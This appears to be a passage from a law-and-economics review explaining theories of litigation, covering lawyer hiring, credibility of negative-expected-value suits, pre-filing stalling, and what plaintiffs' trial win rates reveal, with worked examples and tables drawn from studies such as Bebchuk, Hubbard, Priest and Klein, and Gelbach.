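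### Whether both theories can be true

Gilson and Mnookin, responding to an early version of the study from 1993, doubted that the New Jersey disputes were a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each side can see when the other has hired a lawyer and then hire one too, neither gets exploited, so both can safely start without one. The two sides could make sure of this by agreeing to announce early whether they had hired a lawyer.

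The 2013 version answers that timing matters, because an arbitration often took a year or more, with long gaps between hearings, and a side that hired a lawyer first could gain an advantage before the other caught up. Ashenfelter and colleagues didn't know when each side hired its lawyer, so they couldn't test this. Towns and unions could see what the other side was doing and often met again, yet both sides had lawyers in most cases. Some other employers and unions have avoided this by agreeing to a faster form of arbitration that usually bans lawyers.

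The two theories can both be true because one concerns whether to hire a lawyer and the other concerns what kind to hire. The New Jersey data record whether each side had a lawyer, but not whether that lawyer was cooperative. They are good evidence that each side gained by hiring a lawyer, but weaker evidence that both would have done as well if neither had, because lawyers weren't assigned to disputes at random. In most large lawsuits, the parties can't realistically go without lawyers and can choose only what kind to hire. The student experiment supports Gilson and Mnookin's account of that choice, but only when reputations are reliable and switching lawyers is free. The divorce interviews suggest that a small group of specialists can come close to those conditions, while the growth of commercial law firms has made them harder to meet.

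## Whether the threat to sue would be carried out

Whatever kind of lawyer a party hires, holding out or outwaiting the other side works only if the other side believes the party would go to trial. In the fire case, the plaintiff expects to gain $35,000 from a trial, so the threat to sue is easy to believe. If the plaintiff instead had only a 10% chance of winning the $100,000, the average judgment would be $10,000. Since a trial costs each side $15,000, the plaintiff would lose $5,000 on average by going to trial.

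Economists call this a negative-expected-value suit. The defendant would rather pay up to $25,000 than go to trial. But a defendant who knows the odds also knows that the plaintiff would do better to drop the case, so the defendant seems to have no reason to pay.

Such a suit can be strong on the merits. A plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning $10,000 would still lose money on a trial that cost $15,000.

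### Why filing costs less than defending

Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, start from the fact that a defendant who ignores a complaint loses by default, however weak the claim. Suppose the plaintiff can file for $500, and the defendant would have to spend $5,000 on a reply and on evidence against the claim. If the defendant did so, the plaintiff would give up, because continuing would cost $15,000 and win $10,000 on average. But the defendant would already have spent the $5,000, so it would have been cheaper to pay a demand for $4,500.

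In this model the plaintiff can settle for as much as the defense would cost, or for the whole amount claimed if that is less. Filing is profitable whenever it costs less than the settlement.

The argument depends on the defendant having no cheap way to end the suit. Rosenberg and Shavell point out that courts quickly reject only plainly hopeless claims, and that a skilled lawyer can write a complaint that survives an early request to dismiss it. The argument also depends on the defendant having to pay for a defense before the plaintiff spends anything beyond the cost of filing.

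A defendant who faces many similar suits is in a stronger position. In one of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, a defendant faces 1,000 suits. Evidence useful in all of them costs $20,000, and each suit needs another $50 of work, so the defense costs only $70 per suit. That may be less than a plaintiff would spend on filing. Such a defendant may also fight one suit at a loss to discourage the others.

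### Splitting the cost into stages

*A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) explains how a threat to sue can be credible even if both sides spend at the same time. Litigants pay for a lawsuit gradually, and money already spent no longer affects the decision to continue. Once part of the cost has been paid, a plaintiff may therefore find it worthwhile to finish a suit whose total cost exceeds the expected award.

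Suppose each side in the weak suit pays its $15,000 in three stages of $5,000. The sides can settle before each stage and have equal bargaining power. The analysis starts at the trial and works backward.

- Before the third stage, the plaintiff can spend $5,000 to get a judgment worth $10,000 on average. The plaintiff would accept $5,000 and the defendant would pay $15,000, so they settle for $10,000.
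- Before the second stage, the plaintiff can spend $5,000 to reach that $10,000 settlement. The range is again $5,000 to $15,000, and they settle for $10,000.
- Before the first stage, the same reasoning applies, so they settle for $10,000 at the start.

The plaintiff gets $10,000 without paying for any of the three stages. If the whole $15,000 were due at once, the plaintiff would get nothing.

The threat is believable as long as each stage costs the plaintiff less than the settlement or judgment that follows it. Two stages of $7,500 would meet this condition, but a stage of $11,000 followed by one of $4,000 would not. Bebchuk's *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996) adds that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt.

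The defendant's costs matter too. If each stage cost the defendant only $2,000, the two sides would settle for $8,500 before the third stage, $7,000 before the second and $5,500 before the first.

Croson and Mnookin argued in another 1996 article that paying a lawyer in advance can have a similar effect. A plaintiff who had already paid a nonrefundable $6,000 would have only $9,000 left to pay in costs, less than the average judgment of $10,000.

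### Whether counter-offers remove the threat

*Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007) argues that Bebchuk's result depends on an unrealistic kind of bargaining. In Bebchuk's model, only one side makes an offer before each stage, and the other can only accept or refuse it. Each side is equally likely to make the offer, so they split the surplus evenly on average. In real negotiations, a plaintiff who makes a demand has to wait for an answer, which can be a counteroffer.

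Before the third stage, the plaintiff expects to gain $5,000 by continuing. The defendant can therefore answer every demand, even one for $10,000, with an offer of $5,000 or a dollar more. The plaintiff would gain nothing by rejecting that offer and carrying out the threat to continue, so the defendant has no reason to offer more, and they settle for $5,000. Before the second stage, the plaintiff would have to spend $5,000 to reach that settlement, so continuing isn't worthwhile. The suit is therefore worth nothing at the start.

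Economists call this the outside option principle. A party that can walk away from bargaining can always get what walking away is worth, but threatening to do so won't get it more than that. The principle also affects good claims, so the plaintiff in the original fire case would get only $35,000, the bottom of the settlement range.

Schwartz and Wickelgren find that splitting costs into stages helps defendants instead. Suppose the average judgment would be $50,000, but the defendant can raise a defense that would cut it to $30,000. The plaintiff has no other costs, but the defense would cost each side $24,000, more than the $20,000 it would save the defendant. If that cost were due all at once, the defendant would not carry out a threat to raise the defense.

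Now suppose the cost comes in two stages of $12,000 each. A defendant who has paid for the first stage will also pay for the second, because it costs $12,000 and saves $20,000. The plaintiff would then accept $18,000 to avoid the second stage. Since the first stage lets the defendant settle for $18,000 instead of $50,000, the defendant would pay for it too. At the start, the plaintiff would therefore accept only $6,000.

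Hubbard replies that Schwartz and Wickelgren's argument fits negotiations before a suit better than those during one. After filing, both sides may have to keep paying legal costs while they negotiate, so a defendant who repeats a low offer also loses money. In Hubbard's model of a filed suit, the two sides take turns making offers while their costs mount. They settle immediately for the average judgment, discounted for the wait until trial, plus half the amount by which the defendant's costs exceed the plaintiff's. Without the discount, the weak suit again settles for $10,000.

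The disagreement therefore depends on whether the two sides can negotiate without spending money on the case. If they can pause the case until they finish negotiating, the defendant can safely keep offering $5,000. If filings and depositions continue during negotiations, each refusal costs both sides money, and the plaintiff can hope for more.

### How uncertainty can make a weak suit valuable

In the models so far, the odds stay the same until trial. In Grundfest and Huang's model, the two sides learn something partway through, and the plaintiff can then drop the suit.

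Suppose the weak suit costs each side $3,000 for discovery and then $12,000 for a trial. If discovery will reveal nothing, the suit is worthless, because the plaintiff would not spend $12,000 on a judgment worth $10,000. But suppose discovery is equally likely to show that the plaintiff's chance of winning is 20% or zero. If it is 20%, the average judgment is $20,000, so the plaintiff would go to trial, and with equal bargaining power the case settles for $20,000. If it is zero, the plaintiff drops the suit. An even chance of getting $20,000 is worth $10,000, more than the $3,000 cost of discovery, so the defendant pays $10,000 at the start.

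The table shows the settlement at the start for different amounts of uncertainty and two ways of dividing the $15,000.

| Chance of winning after discovery | Discovery $3,000, trial $12,000 | Discovery $7,500, trial $7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for certain | $0 | $10,000 |
| 9% or 11% | $0 | $10,000 |
| 6% or 14% | $7,000 | $0 |
| 4% or 16% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 0% or 20% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The $0 in the last column is an example of what Grundfest and Huang call a "dead zone". The plaintiff would drop the suit if the chance turned out to be 6%, so discovery offers only an even chance of a $14,000 settlement. That is worth $7,000, less than the $7,500 cost of discovery. With less uncertainty, the plaintiff would continue whatever discovery showed, and with more, good news would be valuable enough to justify the cost.

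This kind of threat can be credible despite the objection about counter-offers. In the example with $3,000 of discovery and a chance of winning of either 20% or zero, suppose the defendant never offers more than the plaintiff would gain from a trial. After good news, the plaintiff would gain $8,000, and an even chance of $8,000 is worth $4,000, which is more than discovery costs. The suit would lose money only if the plaintiff had to commit to a trial before learning anything.

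Grundfest and Huang also claim that enough uncertainty can make the threat to pursue any negative-expected-value suit believable. This claim depends on allowing judgments below zero, in which the plaintiff pays the defendant damages. In one of their examples, the judgment is either 400 or −200, for an average of 100. The suit settles for 200 because the plaintiff can drop it after bad news. They also show that if the worst judgment is zero, the threat is never believable for some suits, and courts rarely order a losing plaintiff to pay damages.

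Even if the two sides agree on the odds, they may disagree about how much discovery will reveal. In the first cost column, a defendant who expects discovery to put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 9% or 11% will pay nothing at the start. A plaintiff who expects 0% or 20% will go ahead with discovery anyway. If discovery puts the chance at 20%, they will settle then, after both have spent $3,000.

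### When the defendant can't tell whether the threat is real

Bebchuk (1987) argues in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* that a plaintiff whose threat is empty can also benefit from the defendant's ignorance. Suppose 60% of plaintiffs have an even chance of winning $100,000 and would go to trial if offered less than $35,000. The other 40% have a 10% chance and would drop the suit rather than go to trial. The defendant can't tell them apart and makes one final offer.

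An offer of $35,000 settles every case. If the defendant offers nothing, the weak plaintiffs drop out, but each trial against a strong one costs the defendant $65,000, for an average of $39,000 per plaintiff. The defendant therefore does better to pay everyone $35,000, including the plaintiffs who would never go to trial. Paying everyone could attract more weak suits. If the share of strong plaintiffs fell below about 54%, the defendant would do better to refuse everyone.

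### Why a good claim may need a lawsuit

A plaintiff with a good claim doesn't need to bluff, but may still have to file before the defendant will settle. In Hubbard's model, the plaintiff has to file because the defendant gains by prolonging the talks.

Suppose filing the fire claim would cost the plaintiff $1,000, and both sides know they would settle for $50,000 as soon as the plaintiff filed. The plaintiff would end up with $49,000, so both sides would be better off agreeing on something between $49,000 and $50,000 without a suit. But until the plaintiff files, the defendant can keep the money while they talk.

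Suppose each exchange of offers takes a month and both sides could earn 6% a year on the money. If the plaintiff demands $49,500, the defendant can wait a month and then offer $49,000, which is all the plaintiff could get by filing at that point. The month's delay costs the plaintiff about $245. A plaintiff who foresees this files immediately. Filing fixes the trial date, so the defendant can no longer gain by stalling, and the two sides settle.

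Stalling is less attractive if talking costs the defendant more than it costs the plaintiff. Let *ρ* be the annual interest rate, *W* the settlement after filing, *F* the cost of filing, and *b*<sub>D</sub> and *b*<sub>P</sub> what a year of talks costs each side. The plaintiff files at once if

*ρ*(*W* − *F*) > (*b*<sub>D</sub> − *b*<sub>P</sub>)/2.

In the example, the left side is $2,940, so the plaintiff files unless a year of talks costs the defendant at least $5,880 more than it costs the plaintiff. Talks fail here because they are cheap, whereas high costs can make them fail in Anderlini and colleagues' model.

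The model implies that people who deal with each other regularly should settle without a suit more often than strangers, because a reputation for stalling would hurt them. It also implies that higher filing costs should lead to more settlements before filing, but for smaller amounts.

Hubbard acknowledges that the result depends on who speaks first. If the defendant makes the first offer, they always settle without a suit. Hubbard thinks it is more natural for the plaintiff to begin, since the plaintiff usually discovers the injury and has to assert the claim. The plaintiff can also have very little to lose by trying to negotiate. If an exchange of offers took a day instead of a month, the plaintiff would lose only about $8 by making a demand first, and most people would probably risk that.

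### Debts that nobody disputes

Hubbard's main evidence comes from debt collection. When the US government sues in federal court to collect defaulted student loans or recover overpaid benefits, 48% of the suits end in a default judgment, compared with 3% of other federal cases. In Taiwan, about 41% of suits over loans and other debts end this way, four times the rate for other suits.

The usual explanations for litigation don't fit these cases. They aren't close, since the defendant doesn't contest them, and the plaintiff doesn't need discovery to find out what the defendant knows. Hubbard argues that the creditor has to sue to stop the debtor from stalling. Once sued, the debtor lets the court enter judgment because fighting costs money and is unlikely to help.

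The figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that many debtors have no money to offer in a settlement. Hubbard accepts that creditors may not know what a debtor can afford, but replies that this problem arises in every kind of case. The reply is weakest for debts, which often go unpaid because the debtor has no money. A stronger test would compare debtors who had the money with those who didn't.

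### Whether interest stops stalling

Courts can add prejudgment interest to an award to compensate the plaintiff for the wait. If the interest fully covers the delay, a defendant should gain nothing by putting off a judgment. But many claims don't qualify. According to Hubbard, Illinois allows this interest only on contract claims for damages that the contract itself fixes. In California, interest on contract claims for an uncertain amount doesn't cover the period before filing, when the defendant is most likely to stall.

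Even full interest may not remove the defendant's reason to stall, because a settlement also reflects the two sides' legal costs. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $25,000 and the plaintiff $15,000. After filing, they would settle for $55,000, which is $50,000 for the average judgment plus $5,000 for half the difference in costs. Interest compensates the plaintiff for delay only on the $50,000, so at 6% the defendant still gains $300 a year by delaying payment of the other $5,000. If talks cost both sides the same, the plaintiff therefore still files. Full interest would be enough if both sides had the same trial costs.

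For the same reason, interest does little about weak suits that settle mainly because defending them is expensive. An interest rate high enough to punish stalling could also let plaintiffs profit by waiting to file.

Hubbard's model suggests that courts should also set firm trial dates. A distant date works as well as an early one, as long as the defendant can't postpone it by prolonging settlement talks.

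### A trial that prevents later disputes

Stalling explains why a suit is filed even when both sides are well informed, but they still settle before trial. *Why Go to Court?* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai, 2014) describes disputes in which both sides do better by going to judgment, because a settlement resolves the dispute only temporarily.

Suppose two neighbors claim the same parking lot, which earns money every year. They can agree to share this year's income, but neither can make a binding promise not to claim the whole lot next year. Each therefore has to spend $5,000 a year on lawyers to maintain a claim. A trial would cost each of them another $15,000 but would permanently decide who owns the lot.

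Let *L* be each side's yearly cost of keeping a claim open, *C* each side's additional cost of a trial, and *δ* the value today of a dollar next year. A trial saves each side all its later yearly costs, which are worth *δL*/(1 − *δ*) today. The two sides can settle only if *C* is at least that much. If *L* is $5,000, *C* is $15,000 and *δ* is 0.8, the later costs are worth $20,000, so each side gains $5,000 on average by going to trial now. The case for a trial is stronger when the dispute would otherwise last longer.

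In another version, each side chooses how much to spend, and spending more improves its chance of winning. Trials are then more likely when the property is more valuable or the two claims are more evenly matched, because both sides would spend more each year.

The model doesn't apply to the fire case, because a single payment can end that dispute. Even the neighbors could avoid a trial if one could buy out the other's claim permanently. The argument is more convincing when later opponents are strangers. McBride and colleagues also model an owner who faces a new challenger each year, as a patent holder might. The owner can't sign a contract with people who haven't appeared yet, but winning one trial may discourage them from suing.

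An experiment tested the basic model on 144 university students. Each student could pay 30 points to prepare a case. If both sides paid, they could divide the property according to their chances of winning or pay another 20 points each to go to court. Some disputes had 100 points at stake. Others had 100 points at stake in each of four rounds, and settling meant paying the 30 points in every round.

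When both students had an even chance of winning a four-round dispute, a settlement left each with 80 points and a trial with 150 on average. Yet they went to trial no more often than in one-round disputes. When the researchers displayed these averages in a further session, longer disputes led to more trials, as the model predicts.

The results were also mixed when one side was stronger. With chances of 25% and 75%, longer disputes led to more trials, as predicted, but 58% of the weaker players never prepared a case, although under the model they should have prepared one. With chances of 10% and 90%, the model predicts no trials, but the trial rate was 11% in short disputes and 20% in long ones.

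The experiment shows that people will sometimes choose a trial to avoid later costs, especially when they can see what it would save. But the researchers fixed the terms of every settlement and didn't let the students agree on a permanent division, so the experiment doesn't show whether real litigants would find such a deal.

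## What plaintiffs' win rates at trial show

Most explanations of why cases go to trial depend on things outsiders can't see, such as how each side rated its chances or what it knew about the facts. Court records do show who won, so economists have used plaintiffs' win rate at trial as the main test of whether trials result from divergent expectations, in which the two sides estimate the odds differently, or from private information.

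### Two opposite predictions

The test is how plaintiffs' win rate changes as trials become rarer. If both sides read the same facts with small errors, only close cases reach trial, and the win rate moves toward 50%. In the coin-toss example, it fell from 65% to 53% as the share of disputes tried fell from 12% to 2%.

If only one side knows the odds, the win rate moves toward an extreme instead. Suppose again that the electrician in the fire case knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the plaintiff makes one final demand. That chance is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. The electricians most likely to lose accept the demand. As trials become more expensive, more electricians settle, and those who still go to trial have stronger defenses.

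| Trial cost for each side | Share of cases tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 83% | 45% |
| $15,000 | 50% | 35% |
| $25,000 | 17% | 25% |

The plaintiffs' win rate could fall toward zero if some claims had no chance of winning, and it would rise toward 100% if the plaintiff were the informed side.

Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, used this contrast to test the two theories against each other. The contrast holds only if there are disputes of every strength. For example, if every plaintiff had at least an even chance of winning, even the best-informed defendants would lose at least half their trials.

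### What American court records show

The simplest test is whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and in most studies they don't. Eisenberg (1990), in *Testing the Selection Effect*, compared win rates across federal districts and types of case with the spread expected if every trial were a fair coin toss. The win rates didn't match that spread, and Eisenberg rejected the 50% hypothesis.

That result is weaker evidence against Priest and Klein than it looks. They predict a 50% win rate only when both sides have equal stakes and almost perfect estimates, and as Klerman and Lee point out, researchers in most studies that check for that rate can't tell whether either condition holds.

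A better test compares groups of cases with different trial rates. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) does this across judges and types of case in the federal courts. Where only about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of them. Where trials were common, win rates varied widely, and some were near zero or 100%. Models based on divergent expectations predict this pattern.

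Waldfogel also estimated the features of Priest and Klein's model that would best explain the trial rates and win rates. In the 1993 version of the paper, Waldfogel inferred that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property rights cases, while defendants have more at stake in tort cases, which are claims over injuries and other wrongs. Outcomes also seemed hardest to predict in tort cases. These estimates assume the model is right, so they can't serve as evidence for it.

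The 1998 study followed cases through the stages of a lawsuit. When judges decided cases before trial, one side tended to win most of them, which Waldfogel took as a sign of private information. By trial, the win rates had moved toward the middle, because early rulings and settlements had removed likely winners as well as likely losers. On this reading, private information matters early in a lawsuit, but by trial the two sides know mostly the same facts and disagree about how a court will judge them. This is plausible because American discovery requires the two sides to share evidence before trial.

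In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Siegelman and Waldfogel tried to avoid the circularity of the earlier estimates by gathering independent evidence on the legal standard, the parties' uncertainty and the difference in their stakes. They compared this evidence with the model's estimates from trial rates and win rates, and the two matched for four of six types of case. They could explain the other two types by letting plaintiffs be more uncertain than defendants. This change is sensible, but it gives the model an extra way to fit the data and assumes that defendants in those cases knew more.

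Kessler, Meites and Miller (1996) examined why plaintiffs' win rates differ from 50%. According to Klerman and Lee, the study found that the win rate was 3.8% lower when defendants had more at stake, but this was only borderline significant. Other factors did more to explain the differences, including private information, disputes about the amount of damages instead of liability, and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients.

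### Why defendants win most malpractice trials

Plaintiffs win well under half of trials over medical malpractice, defective products and employment discrimination. Priest and Klein's model can explain this if defendants have more to lose than plaintiffs have to gain. A doctor found liable for malpractice, for instance, loses reputation as well as money.

*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000) offers a different explanation, which is that these defendants know whether they were careful and the plaintiffs don't. In the model, the defendant makes an offer, and a plaintiff who rejects it can go to trial or drop the case. The model also includes the possibility that the court makes a mistake.

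Suppose half the electricians in fire disputes were careless, and a court would find 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones liable. The stakes and costs are the same as in the fire case.

- Careful electricians offer nothing. A plaintiff who knew that the electrician had been careful would drop the case, because a trial would cost $15,000 and win only $10,000 on average.
- Most careless electricians pay $75,000, which is what the plaintiff would expect to gain from a trial against them. One in 15 offers nothing, in the hope of passing for careful.
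- Plaintiffs who receive no offer go to trial five times out of seven, which is just often enough to stop more careless electricians from bluffing.

Fifteen of every 16 electricians who reach trial were careful, so plaintiffs win only 15% of trials. They would win half if every dispute were tried.

The low win rates fit both explanations. Hylton argues that a comparison of judges and juries supports the private-information explanation. Clermont and Eisenberg found in 1992 that plaintiffs in product liability and malpractice cases won less often before juries than before judges, although most people expect juries to be more sympathetic. A doctor's reputation is at stake in both kinds of trial, so unequal stakes can't easily explain the difference.

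In Hylton's model, a jury's sympathy changes which cases settle. If juries found 14% of careful electricians liable instead of 10%, plaintiffs would have more reason to go to trial after receiving no offer. Only one careless electrician in 75 could then get away with bluffing. Juries would see fewer careless defendants, so plaintiffs would still win exactly 15% of trials in this example. Hylton shows that the win rate could even fall with a mix of larger and smaller claims.

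Clermont and Eisenberg suggested instead that plaintiffs with strong cases choose trial by judge rather than jury. Hylton replies that if plaintiffs had the better information, they should win more than half of their trials. But this assumes that only one side has private information. In a malpractice case, for example, the doctor may know more about the operation while the patient's lawyer knows more about how the evidence will look in court.

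### Half a million cases from Taiwan

Most of these studies use American records, and several use the same federal data. Chang and Hubbard instead studied 476,709 civil cases that Taiwanese courts closed between 2010 and 2015. Only 24% settled. Plaintiffs won about 86% of the rest, counting partial victories.

Taiwan should be a good place to find the effects of private information, because it has no American-style discovery. Its records also include the amount at stake, which American records often omit. Plaintiffs have little reason to exaggerate a claim, because the filing fee is about 1% of the amount claimed.

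Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by type, region, procedure, level of court and year, and measured how far each group's win rate was from 50%. Groups with a settlement rate ten percentage points higher had win rates about two points closer to 50%. Excluding debt collection cases, which defendants seldom contest, reduced that difference to just over one point. Chang and Hubbard conclude that the results support Priest and Klein and count against models in which only one side has private information.

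This evidence supports the coin-toss model less strongly than the sample size suggests. When plaintiffs start by winning 86% of judgments, anything that removes strong claims will bring the win rate closer to 50%. The private-information model predicts the same change, because informed defendants with weak defenses settle first. The two models' predictions would differ clearly only at much higher settlement rates, where the win rate would level off near 50% under the coin-toss model but keep falling under the private-information model.

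The pattern also disappeared among claims worth more than $75,000, which Chang and Hubbard singled out because they most resemble American federal cases. Chang and Hubbard also compared tort cases, in which defendants probably know more, with contract, trademark and labor cases, in which both sides can usually see what happened. Win rates were further from 50% in tort cases, as one might expect if private information pushes them toward an extreme. But the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win.

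Larger claims also settled less often, which fits the coin-toss model well if disagreement about the odds matters more when more money is at stake. Excluding debt collection cases, a tenfold increase in claim size was associated with a settlement rate about 3.5 percentage points lower. Models of private information also predict this pattern, but it counts against the idea that fear of a large loss makes people settle big cases.

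Win rates were also closer to 50% in larger cases. This is puzzling because larger cases settled less often, which should leave win rates further from 50%. One possible reason is that a small claim is worth filing only if it is very likely to succeed, while a large one can be worth filing with a lower chance of success. The same reasoning should apply to appeals, but the win rate on appeal didn't fall as the stakes rose.

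Klerman and Lee reviewed the whole literature in 2025 and found only modest support for the 50% prediction, but much stronger support for the broader claim that tried cases differ from settled ones.

### Why rival models can fit the same win rate

Shavell showed in 1996 that a simple model of private information, with only two kinds of case, can produce any win rate. This is a reason to doubt that win rates could settle the argument.

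Suppose half of all electricians have a strong defense and half a weak one, and only the electrician knows which. If the plaintiff's chance of winning is 20% against the first group and 80% against the second, the plaintiff's best demand is $95,000. Electricians with a weak defense pay it and the others go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of trials. Plaintiffs would win 45% of trials if the chances were 45% and 90%, and 60% if the chances were 60% and 95%. Private information is therefore consistent with a win rate near 50% and with a high one.

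Shavell thought that plaintiffs' win rates tended toward 50% when both sides had equally good and very accurate information. Gelbach, in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, shows that such information isn't enough to produce that result. Suppose the two sides correctly agree about the outcome in 98% of disputes. In another 1%, each side is sure it will win, and in the last 1%, each is sure it will lose. Only the disputes in which each side is sure it will win go to trial. If the plaintiff is right in 30% of those, the win rate at trial is 30%, however rare such disputes become. Priest and Klein get 50% because they assume that errors are equally likely in either direction and that disputes are spread smoothly around the legal standard.

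To prove that a general version of Priest and Klein's model can match any other, Gelbach reduces every model to three parts:

- what each side believes about the plaintiff's chance of winning;
- the plaintiff's actual chance of winning, given those beliefs;
- the probability that the case goes to trial, given those beliefs.

The coin-toss model's rule can send the same cases to trial as Shavell's model, without anyone making a strategic demand. In a version of Shavell's model, the plaintiff's chance of winning is either 20% or 80%. The electrician knows which it is, but the plaintiff's estimate before bargaining is 50%. If settling would save the two sides $20,000 in all, the coin-toss rule sends a case to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 points above the electrician's. Electricians who put the plaintiff's chance at 20% are 30 points below the plaintiff's estimate, so they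 go to trial. Those who put it at 80% settle. Plaintiffs therefore win 20% of the cases that go to trial, as they do in Shavell's model.

The $20,000 is less than the $30,000 that a trial costs in the fire case, but a researcher who sees only court records doesn't know the costs and can't use them to rule out the $20,000. Gelbach lets costs and stakes vary from case to case, so the model can match any win rate.

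Even with better data, researchers might be unable to reject the coin-toss rule. Gelbach considers a researcher who knows both sides' costs and stakes, the trial rate and the win rate, and can assume that each side's beliefs are right on average. He gives two conditions under which these figures would contradict the rule. If 10% of disputes go to trial, one condition requires the savings from settling to exceed 90% of what the plaintiff has at stake. The other also requires high costs or a plaintiff with much less at stake than the defendant.

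Chang and Hubbard acknowledge this problem and respond by deciding in advance what would count against a theory. They assume that hidden differences in stakes, information and case strength don't explain the main patterns unless there was a reason to expect those differences beforehand. This makes a real test possible, but the result depends on whether the assumption is right.

The two theories also overlap, as in the model by Klerman and colleagues, where each side has its own reading of the same facts. Most cases that go to trial in this model are close, but the side that makes the final offer tends to win. The table shows how often that side wins when a trial costs each side a third of the judgment.

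| How accurate the court is | Plaintiffs' win rate when the plaintiff makes the offer |
|---|---|
| It always decides correctly | 68% |
| Plaintiffs also win a third of the cases they should lose | 78% to 80% |
| Plaintiffs win a third of the cases they should lose and lose a third of those they should win | 55% to 59% |

If the defendant made the offer instead, the 68% win rate in the first row would become 32%. If each side were equally likely to make the offer, the rate would be 50%. When both sides submit sealed figures, the rate can also be 50%, but not if one side always insists on the same amount. A plaintiff who does this settles with defendants who expect to lose and faces only the more confident ones at trial.

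A win rate of 68% could therefore come from close cases in which plaintiffs made the offers, from a court that favors plaintiffs, or from plaintiffs who knew more than defendants. There is evidence that trial win rates cluster around the middle when trials are rare. This counts against the simplest models, in which one side knows everything relevant, but it can't distinguish honest disagreement from private information held by both sides.

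### Whether a change in the win rate reveals a change in the law

Lawyers and reformers often want to know whether the law has moved in plaintiffs' favor when plaintiffs start winning more trials after a new statute or ruling. Priest and Klein thought that win rates couldn't answer this, while Klerman and Lee think they often can.

The best evidence for Klerman and Lee's view comes from Siegelman and Donohue's 1995 study of employment discrimination. In a recession, dismissed workers take longer to find new jobs and can claim more lost pay, so they have reason to bring weaker cases. Plaintiffs' win rates were lower in suits filed during recessions, whereas they should have stayed the same if win rates were unrelated to the quality of the cases.

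Siegelman and Donohue took this to mean that Priest and Klein's selection effect is real but incomplete. Hylton reads the same result as evidence against their model and for private information, since a recession also means fewer dismissals are due to discrimination. Either way, the mix of disputes affected trial outcomes. Klerman and Lee add that many studies have linked verdicts to judges' race, gender or the president who appointed them. Those differences shouldn't appear in win rates if parties fully adjusted their settlement decisions to each judge.

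Gelbach is much more cautious, because a change in the law also affects which cases settle, and that can outweigh the change's direct effect on verdicts. He illustrates this with a model in which defendants know the odds and claims come in three strengths. The same thing can happen in the fire case. Suppose the plaintiff's chance of winning is 20%, 50% or 85%, and only the electrician knows which. A new law then strengthens three of every 12 claims.

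| | Claims with a 20% chance | 50% chance | 85% chance | Plaintiff's best demand | Claims tried | Win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 4 | 4 | 4 | $100,000 | 8 of 12 | 35% |
| New law turns three weak claims into very strong ones | 1 | 4 | 7 | $100,000 | 5 of 12 | 44% |
| New law turns three weak claims into middling ones | 1 | 7 | 4 | $65,000 | 1 of 12 | 20% |

Both new laws help plaintiffs, but the second lowers their win rate at trial from 35% to 20%. Under that law, so many claims are middling that the plaintiff does better to ask for less and settle them, which leaves only the weakest claim for trial.

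Klerman and Lee's result that the win rate rises when the law becomes more favorable to plaintiffs holds only under conditions that exclude cases like this. In the three-strength example, the new law must increase the number of very strong claims by a larger proportion than the number of middling ones. In Priest and Klein's model, the condition concerns how quickly disputes become rarer away from the most common kind. The bell curve meets this condition, but Gelbach points out that Student's *t* with 50 degrees of freedom, which looks almost identical on a graph, does not. Nobody can measure the strength of every dispute well enough to tell which curve is right.

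A rising win rate is still some evidence that the law has become more favorable to plaintiffs, especially if the trial rate has hardly changed. A large change in the trial rate suggests that different cases are reaching trial. In the last row of the table, the share of claims tried falls from two-thirds to one-twelfth. The plaintiff's average result across settlements and trials rises from about $46,700 to $60,000, an improvement that would show up in settlement data but not in the win rate.

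### What settled cases add

Records of settled cases let researchers compare them directly with tried cases, but most settlements leave little public information about the merits. Klerman and Lee describe several studies that overcame this problem.

In what they consider perhaps the best test, Studdert and Mello (2007) asked medical experts to review malpractice claim files, including those of settled claims, and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the claims tried would involve one.

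This is strong evidence that settlement isn't random, and it explains why a low win rate needn't mean that courts are hostile to patients. It doesn't show why the better claims settled. Doctors may have known which claims were good, or they may have had more to lose than the patients had to gain.

Records from thirteenth-century England include verdicts in cases that the parties had already settled. Private citizens could prosecute crimes, and at first they could settle with the accused. Judges later stopped honoring these settlements and asked juries for a verdict anyway. Klerman (2012) compared these verdicts with those in cases that had not settled, from a period when the change probably still surprised people. The rate of guilty verdicts in one group was more than twice that in the other.

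Not every comparison shows such a difference. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) used confidential statements that New York City lawyers filed when they closed contingency-fee cases. They multiplied each trial award by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning and compared the results with settlements. The averages and distributions were almost identical. Because the method applies one chance of winning to every case, it is better at detecting selection by the size of a claim than by its strength. Lederman (1999), however, found that larger disputes in the US Tax Court were more likely to go to trial.

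## Whether overconfidence explains trials and late settlements

Win rates can't show whether trials come from honest disagreement or hidden facts, but researchers can also ask both sides what they expect. In the coin-toss model, each side is as likely to underrate its case as to overrate it, and trials come from disputes in which both err in their own favor. If litigants usually overrate their cases, such disputes will be much more common. Seabury and Talley (2003), in *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms*, describe this "optimism" model, in which unfounded optimism prevents settlement, as one of the literature's two main approaches.

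Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge in one's own favor. In a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, people imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Those who imagined working the ten hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair pay, while those who imagined the other person working them thought $30.29 was fair.

### Two readings of the same accident

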